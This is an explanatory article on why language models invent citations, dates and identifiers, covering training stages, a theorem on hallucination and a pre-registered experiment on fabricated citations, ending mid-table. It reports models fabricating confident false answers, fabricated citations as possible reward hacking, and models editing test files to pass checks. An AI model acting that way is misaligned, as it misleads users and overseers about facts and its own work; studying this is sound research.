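# Why language models invent citations, dates and identifiers: training that rewards an answer over "I don't know"

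## How models are trained to answer, and what counts as an invented detail

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When asked for an exact fact, they sometimes give a false one in the correct format, such as a court decision that no court issued, a birthday that is off by half a year, or a registration number that belongs to nobody. This is usually called hallucination, meaning a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. A fabricated specific is one kind of hallucination, an exact-looking citation, date, code or number that is false or refers to nothing.

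OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of their colleague Adam Tauman Kalai, and it gave three different dates, all wrong, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). A model can respond to such a request by giving the right date, giving a wrong one, or abstaining, which means declining to give the requested answer. It can abstain by saying "I don't know" or, less directly, by asking which Adam Kalai the user has in mind. A hedged guess falls somewhere between an answer and an abstention.

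Which of the three a model gives depends heavily on how its developers trained it.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers train a chatbot in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence for one family of models from the Allen Institute for AI: text prediction, then supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the first stage took about 47 days and the other three together took about nine. Nearly everything such a model can recall about Kalai, or anyone else, comes from the first stage.

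During pretraining, the model reads an enormous body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its penalty is −log *p*, which is small when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* nears 0. Nobody labels the statements in the text as true or false.

This stage produces a base model, which continues the text it is given rather than answering it, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, explains. Given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", it continues with a date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* to show what happens when the training text never mentions the birthday: the model has learned that a date belongs there and how to write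 one, but not which date is correct. At this stage, "I don't know" is treated like any other string of words. It is likely wherever the writers of the training text tended to use it, and biographies seldom do. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that adding more of it to the training text would not solve the problem either.

Base models are calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often they are right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested this on trivia and mathematics questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped the ones that meant the same thing, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. When base models answered without reasoning first, confidence matched accuracy in nearly every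 test. This happens because a model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time could reduce its training penalty by lowering its confidence, and long training leaves few such easy gains.

A calibrated model can still hallucinate. A base model with no information about Kalai's birthday might assign equal probability to all 365 dates. It would be perfectly calibrated, but any date it printed would read as a fact.

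Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to answer requests. Developers collect requests paired with good responses, and the model learns to reproduce the responses word by word, under the same penalty as before. Whether "I don't know" is rewarded now depends on the examples. An example that gives Kalai's date of birth teaches the model to recall the date if the base model had already learned it, and to state a date without grounds if it had not. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reviews several controlled studies in which fine-tuning on facts unknown to the base model increased hallucination, and *PRISM* (2026) attributes the same effect to imitation of fixed answers.

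Training examples can also teach a model to admit uncertainty. *R-Tuning* (2023) split the training questions into those the model was certain about and those it was not, and added "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to the answers. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes asking the model the same question in several wordings and, if it is not reliably right, training it to answer "I don't know". But earlier work surveyed in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) found that this habit carries over poorly from one subject to another and that further fine-tuning can erode it.

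Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, with a judgment of which answer is better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgments as a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, learns from the pairs directly, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. In both methods, whether training favours "I don't know" depends on the judge. A judge who looks up Kalai's birthday will prefer "I don't know" to a wrong date, but one who doesn't look it up may prefer the wrong date because it seems to answer the question.

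There is decent evidence that reward models and human raters penalize hedged answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models the same wrong answer in two versions, one plain and one that opened with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five preferred the plain version. When the hedge was added to a correct answer instead, the reward models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. The human raters examined in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) did not favor emphatic answers, but they did mark down hedged ones. Neither finding compares an outright "I don't know" with a wrong date, so the claim in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) that this kind of training can treat abstention as unhelpful is only a reasonable extrapolation from them.

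The last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, replaces the judge with a program. The program checks each of the model's attempts against a fixed rule, and training makes successful attempts more likely. For the birthday, the program would compare the model's date with a stored one and give 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Under this binary grading, "I don't know" scores the same 0 as a wrong date, so a guess can only help. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) also notes that no reward signal applies to declining to answer.

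This stage includes hardly any questions about birthdays, so that argument needs a qualification. According to *OLMo-Detect*, the well-known Tülu 3 recipe uses two collections of mathematics problems and a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check. Any effect on a question about Kalai would have to be indirect. A model that never gains by declining a mathematics problem would have to lose the habit of declining other questions too, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* argues that it does. The same paper treats benchmarks, the public tests on which developers compare models, as a second source of pressure, separate from the training signal. Most popular benchmarks also use binary grading, and Kalai and colleagues point out that developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by those scores.

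Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured the effect of the whole training sequence on one model. After each stage, they asked a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, 22,267 factual questions. They counted an answer as confident if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 0.95. The first two columns of figures show shares of all questions, and the last shows wrong answers as a share of confident answers.

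| After this stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong among confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| Preference tuning | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Confident right answers nearly quadrupled, so much of the effect of the later stages was to make the model more confident in general. But confidence also became a less reliable sign that an answer was correct. The pattern was less consistent in a second lineage, built on Mistral-7B, where confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning and then rose to 655 after preference tuning. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to longer sentences, whose filler words lower the average probability. Nakkiran and colleagues, also working with Mistral-7B, found the base and fine-tuned versions better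 calibrated than the preference-tuned one. They had expected this because preference tuning drops the penalty that keeps probabilities calibrated.

### Four ways for a citation to be wrong

A date of birth is either right or wrong, but a citation can be wrong in four ways, because it has several parts (authors, title, journal or court, year and often an identifying code) and is supposed to support a claim.

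A cited source may not exist, but even then the citation is seldom invented from nothing. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked the reference lists of 50 survey papers about language models and found 13 fabricated references, nine of them assembled partly from real publications. One credits Lin, Chen and Liu with a paper called "ContrastiveMix" on understanding speech in several languages. The real ContrastiveMix is by Do, Lee and Hwang and is about information retrieval.

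A model may cite a real source but get some of its details wrong, such as the year or the page numbers. Earlier measurements collected in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) show that models do best on titles and worst on the DOI, the permanent code that publishers register for an article.

A citation may correctly describe a real source that doesn't support the claim. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, calls such a citation misgrounded. A catalogue search won't expose the error, because the entry will match the citation. Someone has to compare the claim with the source, so *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) treats this as a different task from looking for invented references.

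Finally, a model may attach a real identifier to the wrong details. İlter found the correct identifier for Self-Refine, a 2023 paper by Madaan and colleagues, alongside an invented list of authors and a title with "with GPT-4" added. A reader who looks up the identifier will find a real paper and may well check no further.

Researchers classify these errors differently, so their counts differ. Naboulsi counts a real work cited with the wrong year or journal as real, but counts a real title with another work's authors as fabricated. *CiteAudit* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a citation is hallucinated if no authoritative record matches all its essential fields (title, authors, identifier, venue and year). Read literally, this definition makes a citation with one wrong year a hallucination. Comparing fabrication rates across studies therefore means little without knowing which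 rule each study used.

### What citations, dates and identifiers have in common

Citations, dates and identifiers all have a regular format, and text prediction learns formats best. A model that has read millions of dates will not write a date such as 32 March. In several of İlter's fabricated references, the DOI had the correct form and even the publisher's correct opening digits, which is how the references got past a casual reader.

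However, a model cannot work out a detail's value from its format. OpenAI compares this to image recognition. Software can learn to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, but no amount of training will let it work out a pet's birthday from a photograph. Similarly, a language model can learn spelling from patterns in text, but it cannot infer a person's date of birth that way. Citations are a partial exception because published work appears repeatedly, on home pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so a model has several chances to learn it. Kalai and colleagues accept that their argument from rare facts does not explain invented references well. They suspect that these occur because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

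Checking the value also requires a lookup. A program can verify a sum directly, but it has to search the published literature to check whether a reference exists. Lookups can also go wrong. Naboulsi ran citations from language models through five databases, and the automatic verdicts agreed with a human checker on only 46% of a sample. İlter's first audit reported that 17.0% of references could not be traced. The corrected audit put fabrications at 0.14%, because the software had garbled many valid references while extracting them from PDF files. Naboulsi argues that most training pipelines skip checking because it is expensive. If so, a fabricated citation receives the same reward as a real one. A model that exploited this would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for.

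### Memory, search and four explanations

A model answers from memory when it has only what its parameters retain of the training text. Many chatbots can also search the web or a database and take the answer from what they find, and developers can train a model to decide when to search. If Kalai's birthday is on a public page, a model with search can read the date instead of recalling it. The model still needs to abstain sometimes, because some birthdays aren't on any page. It may also retrieve the wrong document or misuse the right one. Magesh and colleagues (2025), whose figures Naboulsi cites, found error rates of 17 to 33% in commercial legal research tools that query a database of cases before they answer.

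There are four explanations for why a model without a reliable date gives one anyway, and more than one can apply to the same answer. The first is that training and grading give "I don't know" no credit, so models learn to guess. The second is that the fact never entered the model, or the model cannot retrieve it, and it produces a plausible substitute. Third, the model may supply a date or a source because the user asked for one and it has learned to follow instructions. Fourth, the model's internal signal for whether it knows something may be wrong, so it treats an unfamiliar name as familiar and answers when it would otherwise have abstained.

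## A question about a birthday: why guessing scores better than admitting ignorance

In May 2025, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday. They told it to reply with a day and month if it knew. In three attempts it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, although his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each invented a different title and gave a wrong year, and two also named the wrong university. Both tests appear in the preprint that OpenAI released that September.

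One weakness of the birthday test is that the prompt specified a format for the date but none for declining, so the model may simply have followed the format. *Paper close reading*, a forum post from April 2026, reports a repeat of the test on newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 declined to give a date. DeepSeek's default chat model gave wrong dates three times in a row, and its reasoning mode did no better. But when the prompt offered the option of admitting ignorance, the DeepSeek model took it, with or without reasoning. So that model could abstain on this question, and the prompt's wording affected whether it did.

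The format can't be the whole explanation, though. In November 2025, Kalai and his co-authors asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. The question didn't specify a format for the answer, but all three still gave specific, wrong expansions, such as DeepSeek's "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

Kalai and colleagues published their full explanation in *Nature* in April 2026. They argue that training a model to predict text leads it to make up facts it hasn't learned, and that scoring models by accuracy then gives developers too little reason to train them to stop.

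### Why text prediction leads to invented facts

A base model can also be used to test whether a text is valid, by counting the text as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model that does badly on this test must also produce errors when it writes.

To set up the test, take all the plausible texts of some kind, such as statements of people's birthdays. Let *V* be the number of valid ones and *E* the number of erroneous ones. Half of the test items are valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in the source text, meaning the wider body of writing that the training data sample. The other half are errors, picked evenly from all *E*. The cutoff is a probability of 1/*E*, and the misclassification rate is the share of items that fall on the wrong side of it. Then:

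error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model's output is an error, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The proof assumes that the source text contains no errors, so the result does not depend on the model copying mistakes.

The factor of two comes from how the test is built. If the test wrongly accepts an error, the model must have given that text a probability above 1/*E*, but the text makes up only 1/(2*E*) of the test. The model therefore writes that error at least twice as often as it appears as a mistake on the test.

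If the test wrongly rejects some valid texts, those texts make up twice as large a share of the source text as of the test, because valid texts fill only half the test. A calibrated model has to give the texts below the cutoff the same total probability as they have in the source text. Valid texts below the cutoff can account for at most *V*/*E* of that probability, because there are at most *V* of them and each has a probability of at most 1/*E*. The rest goes to errors.

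The birthday example shows how close the formula's minimum error rate can be to the actual one. A base model that knows nothing about a person might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the test rejects every date, including the right one. Its only mistakes are on the valid examples, which make up half the total, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. With *V*/*E* at 1/364 and δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 99.7%, and the actual rate, 364/365, is also about 99.7%.

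The term *V*/*E* is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays. For a true-or-false question it equals 1, and the formula no longer guarantees anything.

The other correction, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cutoff and the share of the source text that they make up. Training pushes δ toward zero because δ is exactly the slope of the training penalty as the probabilities of those texts are scaled together. If the model gave them too much probability in total, scaling them all down would lower the penalty. A small δ is a weaker condition than calibration in the usual sense, which has to hold at every level of confidence.

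Some models never make errors, and the formula has to allow for them. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) work through several in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything is never wrong. It fails the validity test on nearly every valid text, but its δ is close to 1 because the source text consists mostly of other things, so the high failure rate and the high δ cancel out. A perfect copy of the source text is also never wrong, and it passes the validity test almost perfectly. But developers can't build one from a finite sample, and a model that only says "I don't know" is useless for predicting text. Ordinary training produces a model somewhere between the two.

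### Facts that appear only once

How often a base model must guess depends on how many facts it never saw. Nobody can count those directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their number from the facts that appear exactly once. If many birthdays in a large sample appear only once, many others have probably not appeared at all. Kalai and Vempala connected this estimate to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). The 2026 paper extends their result to questions and abstentions.

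The key quantity is the singleton rate, the share of training examples that state a fact found only once in the training data. Abstentions don't count toward it. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

The 20% estimates how often a new question will be about someone whose birthday never appeared in training. The wrong answers need not be about the people who appear once, since the model may have memorized their birthdays. Nothing in training depends on a birthday that never appeared, so the model would be the same if that date were drawn at random after training finished. Its validity test can therefore do no better than chance on such dates, and the formula turns a misclassification rate of 1/2 into an error rate close to 1.

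"At least 20%" is also an approximation of the theorem's bound. With 99% probability, the error rate is at least the singleton rate minus three corrections: δ, 2/364 for birthdays (about half a percentage point), and (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the last correction is nearly 12 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least only about 8%. With a billion examples, it guarantees at least about 19%.

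Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so calibration doesn't force a much higher one. The model memorizes every answer it has seen. For a birthday it hasn't seen, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random. Adding "I don't know" to the training text is therefore not enough, because a calibrated model learns how often writers abstain on a question, not whether it has learned the answer itself.

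The theorem simplifies by assuming that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a fixed set and written in only one way, and that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. The 2024 version makes weaker assumptions, but one of its error terms grows with the size of the training set, so past a certain size the bound guarantees nothing, as *Innovation* (2026) points out. None of the corrections in the 2026 theorem grows in that way, but the theorem relies on the strong assumption that answers are random.

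In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns studied singletons and calibration because experimenters can observe both and change them through the training data. Kalai and colleagues say the results largely confirm the predicted relationship.

### Why later training could remove the errors

Hallucination is still not inevitable in a finished chatbot. OpenAI's preprint gives the simple counterexample of a program that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The program never hallucinates. This is consistent with the formula because the program abstains far more often than ordinary writers do, which makes its δ large.

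Post-training can move a chatbot in the same direction, because the chatbot no longer has to match the source text. Vempala said in a December 2025 talk that post-training could in principle bring hallucination down to zero. The model would only have to recognize which birthdays it hasn't learned, which may be easier than learning more of them. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can answer "I don't know" to a question in it, while a model that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

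A model must lose calibration to do this, but that isn't enough, because a model can also become miscalibrated by growing too confident, as Huang and colleagues found with their Llama model during post-training. So the mathematics of text prediction explains why a base model invents a birthday, but not why a chatbot still does so after developers have spent months trying to stop it. Kalai and colleagues attribute the chatbot's behavior to how models are scored.

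### What a guess is worth

Suppose a model thinks a particular date has a 10% chance of being right. Under binary grading, giving that date earns 0.1 points on average, and abstaining earns nothing. Even a blind guess earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. Some answer must have a chance above zero of being correct, so giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining.

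Web search does not remove this incentive. If a search turns up nothing reliable, guessing still scores at least as well as saying "I don't know", and on average better.

Penalties for wrong answers can make abstaining score better than guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses *L* points, an answer with probability *q* of being right earns *q* − (1 − *q*)*L* on average. Abstaining earns 0, so answering scores better only if *q* − (1 − *q*)*L* > 0, or *q* > *L*/(1 + *L*). The break-even value, *L*/(1 + *L*), is the confidence threshold, *t*.

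| Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score of a 10% guess | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.1 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.8 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.6 | 75% |
| 9 | −8.0 | 90% |

The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2. Its formula, *t*/(1 − *t*), gives 3, which is the figure in the *Nature* version. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at 67%.

Even a small penalty for wrong answers discourages very weak guesses. On a one-point question, a guess with a 10% chance of being right lowers the expected score if the penalty is more than a ninth of a point. School examiners have long used such penalties. Before 2016, the American SAT deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options, according to *Paper close reading*. Guessing therefore helped only if the chance of being right was above 20%. A student who guessed blindly gained nothing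 on average, but one who could rule out a single option did better to guess. Examiners can get the same effect by giving partial credit for a blank. If a blank earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns 0, answering raises the expected score only when the student is more than 75% confident.

No single penalty suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that getting an acronym's expansion wrong does less harm than misstating an elevator's capacity limit. They propose stating the penalty for an error in the question, so that the model has this information when it responds.

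### What the popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues checked how common binary grading is in ten benchmarks from four sources that were influential in June 2025. Two of the sources, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, were collections of benchmarks. The other two were leaderboards for single tests, SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge. Nine of the ten benchmarks use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know".

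The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer.

The survey supports the claim that the best-known scoreboards reward guessing, but ten benchmarks are a small sample, and several of them have little to do with recalling facts. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, a task where abstaining rarely makes sense, and SWE-bench checks whether a software fix passes its tests. Other tests do give credit for abstaining. BBQ, which is part of the full HELM collection, has many questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that such tests carry little weight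 next to the headline scores.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, but a model could get a perfect calibration score while giving a false answer to every question, as long as it stated 0% confidence each time.

### Two models with similar accuracy

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much an accuracy score can leave out. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on it, the newer GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini. They asked the questions first on their own, then with a note saying that only correct answers earned credit and that the model should make its best guess.

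| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini scores 4.6 percentage points higher on accuracy, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. OpenAI says the system card it published with GPT-5 shows the same pattern, with o4-mini right on 24% of questions and wrong on 75%, and the newer model right on 22% and wrong on 26%.

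The results with the guessing instruction are more informative because they compare GPT-5-mini with itself. The share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, and its accuracy rose by 5.8 points, moving past o4-mini's. Only about 9% of the added answers were right, very close to the 10% guess in the worked example. So GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it declined to guess, not because it knew less.

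This comparison is good evidence that accuracy scores reward guessing, but it isn't evidence that they made o4-mini prone to guessing, since the two models differ in many other ways. The comparison also shows that a developer can train a model to abstain more and release it even if it loses a little accuracy on a test such as SimpleQA.

### How the scoring reaches the model

A benchmark score does not adjust a model's weights, the numbers that training changes. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the preprint that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Benchmarks can therefore contribute to hallucinations only if something connects their scores to training.

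Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because developers choose their methods partly by benchmark scores. A method that makes a model abstain more will often lower its accuracy, which makes developers less likely to choose it. Kalai and colleagues tested one such method, which asks a model the same question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. It reduced wrong answers in all four frontier models they tried, but it also reduced accuracy, in GPT-5's case from 49% to 42%. They do not document a case in which a developer rejected a more honest model for this reason.

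*Paper close reading* challenges this account by asking why, if developers train for benchmark scores, the leading companies' models hallucinate less while their scores keep rising. Kalai and colleagues agree that hallucination has fallen substantially since the early models. A model that learns more facts can score higher and hallucinate less, and developers also work on hallucination directly. Selection by benchmarks is therefore one pressure among several, and nobody has measured how strong it is.

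Reinforcement learning on checkable answers could encourage guessing more directly than leaderboards do. When the training reward is binary, a guess has some chance of earning it, while "I don't know" has none. The habit would still have to spread from mathematics problems to questions about birthdays. Researchers can test this explanation by changing the reward and retraining the model.

A third possibility is that the judges make mistakes. *Paper close reading* suggests that human raters and reward models often can't tell a plausible false date from a true one, and so reward the false one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that language models used as judges favor longer answers and sometimes mark fluent falsehoods as correct. Kalai and colleagues mention the same fault in grading mathematics.

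Such mistakes make guessing more attractive than the table above suggests. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 point, but the judge mistakenly gives full credit to 45% of wrong answers. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns the point about half the time (10% because it is right, and roughly 40% because the judge missed the error) and loses a point the other half. It roughly breaks even, although the penalty was supposed to discourage any guess with less than a 50% chance of being right.

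*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) develops this idea as an economic model in which an evaluator tries to pick the better-informed response. A system without access to the truth invents an answer to improve its chance of being chosen. In the simplest version of the model, its inventions have the same overall distribution as truthful answers, so the evaluator can't spot them by looking for unusual ones. This fits the way invented birthdays and citations look, but the result is about idealized strategic players and doesn't measure how any chatbot was trained.

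Users may add to the pressure to guess. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* objects that a chatbot that answered only above 75% confidence would give people a worse experience. This objection to the remedy doesn't refute the explanation that benchmarks reward guessing. If users do prefer confident answers, developers have a commercial reason to reward guessing even if the benchmarks are reformed.

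### The trouble with references

The singleton result explains errors about birthdays well but errors about published references poorly, as Kalai and colleagues accept. Other texts mention most papers repeatedly, so few references should be singletons. The theorem would therefore predict few errors, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations.

This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate, but it means there must be another cause. Kalai and colleagues suggest a poor model, one that can't represent the facts accurately or hasn't learned to, even though the training data contain them.

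They illustrate this with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two words before it. Such a model can't correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". Both end in "out of", so the model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". It will be wrong at least half the time across the two sentences, however often they appear in its training data. Modern models have a similar difficulty with counting letters. In each of ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. It receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

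The same explanation is plausible for invented references, but the paper includes no measurements to support it. By contrast, it proves the trigram result and demonstrates the letter-counting one. The theory therefore explains invented birthdays much better than invented articles.

The singleton result might still explain errors in parts of a citation, because it applies to individual facts rather than whole papers. A paper whose title appears fifty times may have its DOI or page numbers printed only once or twice. This would fit the finding that models do best on titles and worst on DOIs, though nobody has yet shown that rarity is the reason.

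Requests for sources also differ from the theorem's questions in that a question like "Which paper shows that this treatment works?" may have many correct answers or none. If no such paper exists, no amount of training data would supply a real reference, and the only correct response is to say so. A judge who gives that response no credit, or who rewards an invented paper without looking it up, encourages the model to name one anyway.

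### Can a model tell what it doesn't know?

*Incentives or Ontology*, a rebuttal from December 2025, rejects the emphasis on scoring altogether. It argues that rewards can change how a model behaves but can't connect its words to the world. According to the paper, Kalai and colleagues assume that a model represents facts and can detect when one is missing, but language models are not built to do that.

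The rebuttal is right that a reward for abstaining won't teach a model anyone's birthday, but it covers only the theory's account of incentives, and half of the theory concerns facts that text prediction can't supply. The SimpleQA results are also evidence against the rebuttal's stronger claim. GPT-5-mini was right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer without being told to guess, but on only about 9% of the extra ones it answered when told to, so it must have had some usable signal of what it didn't know.

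That signal is far from perfect. GPT-5-mini still gave more wrong answers than right ones on the plain questions. When Kalai and colleagues told four frontier models that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer, all four guessed so often that they would have scored better by never answering. Since the prompt rewarded abstaining, their errors point to a faulty sense of what they know, or to a habit of answering that the prompt could not override.

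Naboulsi makes the narrower criticism that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for answering as causes but do not separate the two empirically. In the birthday test, both make the same answer more likely. DeepSeek-V3 lacked the date, and its training may also have taught it to give one anyway. To tell these causes apart, an experiment needs questions on which a model knows about equally little but the honest answer differs.

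## Asking for sources before and after post-training: a pre-registered experiment

Naboulsi built a set of questions that ask for sources. Some of the sources exist but are so obscure that a model has probably not memorized them, and others don't exist. The model should admit that it can't recall an obscure source, and say that a nonexistent one doesn't appear to exist.

To find out whether fake citations are a form of reward hacking, Naboulsi put these questions to models saved before, during and after post-training, using four prompts.

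### When a measure and its purpose come apart

Reward hacking means doing well on a measure at the expense of its purpose. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) studies it in programming. A model asked to write a program that passes a set of tests can copy the expected answers into its code or edit the test files. The program may then pass every test even though it doesn't work.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward, which measures what the designers want, from the proxy reward, which training uses in its place. A proxy is hackable if some change in behavior would raise the expected proxy reward and lower the expected true reward. They also proved that if a model can mix behaviors in any proportion, an imperfect proxy is unhackable only when one of the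 two rewards never varies.

A count of unchecked citations fits the definition of a hackable proxy for being well sourced. An evaluator who counts sources without looking them up will score an answer with three invented references above an answer with one real reference, although a reader who wanted to consult the sources would prefer the second.

But *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a hackable proxy doesn't have to produce a bad model. To call fake citations reward hacking, a researcher would also have to show that training rewarded something like the count, and that this reward caused the model to invent citations. Naboulsi tested for several patterns that should appear if it did. Naboulsi did not test for intentional deception and makes no claim about it.

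### The questions, models and prompts

Naboulsi registered the hypotheses, the statistical analysis and the rules for excluding data in May 2026, before generating any of the answers. This practice, called pre-registration, makes it harder to choose an analysis because of the result it gives.

The 900 questions cover US federal case law, science and medicine equally. In each field, 100 questions are about well-known sources, such as Supreme Court opinions and heavily cited papers. Another 100 are about obscure sources, which other works have cited between 2 and 49 times. The last 100 are about sources that Naboulsi made up, after checking four databases for real works with a similar title or meaning. The real sources all date from before 2023, so that they could have been in every model's training data.

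The twelve models are checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. They come from three families, each with a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, a version after preference tuning, and the final release. Two families start from Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and follow the open recipe that Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published in *Tülu 3*. The third is OLMo 2, with 13 billion parameters.

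Every checkpoint answered every question four times, with a different prompt each time:

- The plain prompt was the question alone.
- The citation prompt also asked for at least two academic citations, with authors, year, title, and venue or DOI.
- The abstention prompt told the model to admit it if it wasn't certain that a source existed, because "uncertainty is preferred over a wrong citation".
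- The length prompt asked for at least three substantive paragraphs and did not mention sources.

This produced 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. Naboulsi first looked up each citation in five databases. A language model with web search then judged the 31,980 citations that the databases had not confirmed. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fabricated. An answer without citations counted as clean, whether the model had declined or answered without sources. Naboulsi left out the 355 answers that cited only sources nobody could verify either way.

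The original plan was to accept every citation that the databases confirmed, but 8 of 20 such citations in a hand-checked sample were fabricated. Naboulsi therefore sent 6,852 more citations to the judge, which rejected 1,836 of them. The study reports results both with this correction and under the original plan.

Neither version measures misgrounded citations, which point to real works that don't support the claim. The judge was instructed to check only whether a source existed, so a citation to a real paper counted as real even if the paper never reported what it was cited for.

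### What the request for citations did

The table gives the share of answers with a fabricated citation. The figures in brackets follow the original plan.

| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9.0% (8.7%) | 34.2% (31.7%) |
| Citation | 0.8% (0.7%) | 73.7% (57.2%) |

Asking for citations raised fabrication by 39.5 percentage points in post-trained models and lowered it by 8.3 points in base models. The two changes differ by 47.8 points, or 33.5 under the original plan, and by more than 42 points in each of the three fields. These estimates come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between checkpoints and questions. The raw fabrication rate rose from 39.5% to 68.9% in post-trained models and fell from 15.8% to 2.5% in base models.

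Each checkpoint had the same weights under both prompts, so its knowledge can't have changed. Only the request did.

Asking for citations may increase fabrications by making answers longer, which leaves more room for citations. The length prompt tests this. Post-trained models produced fabrications in 45.5% of answers to the length prompt, about 11 points more than with the plain prompt. With the citation prompt, the rate was another 28.4 points higher, or 12.6 points higher under the original plan. Length therefore explains some of the effect, but not most of it.

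The effect also depended on what the question was about. The next table gives raw shares for all twelve checkpoints together.

| Source asked about | Plain | Citation | Abstention | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 16.2% | 44.9% | 11.4% | 13.8% |
| Obscure | 29.4% | 50.9% | 8.2% | 30.3% |
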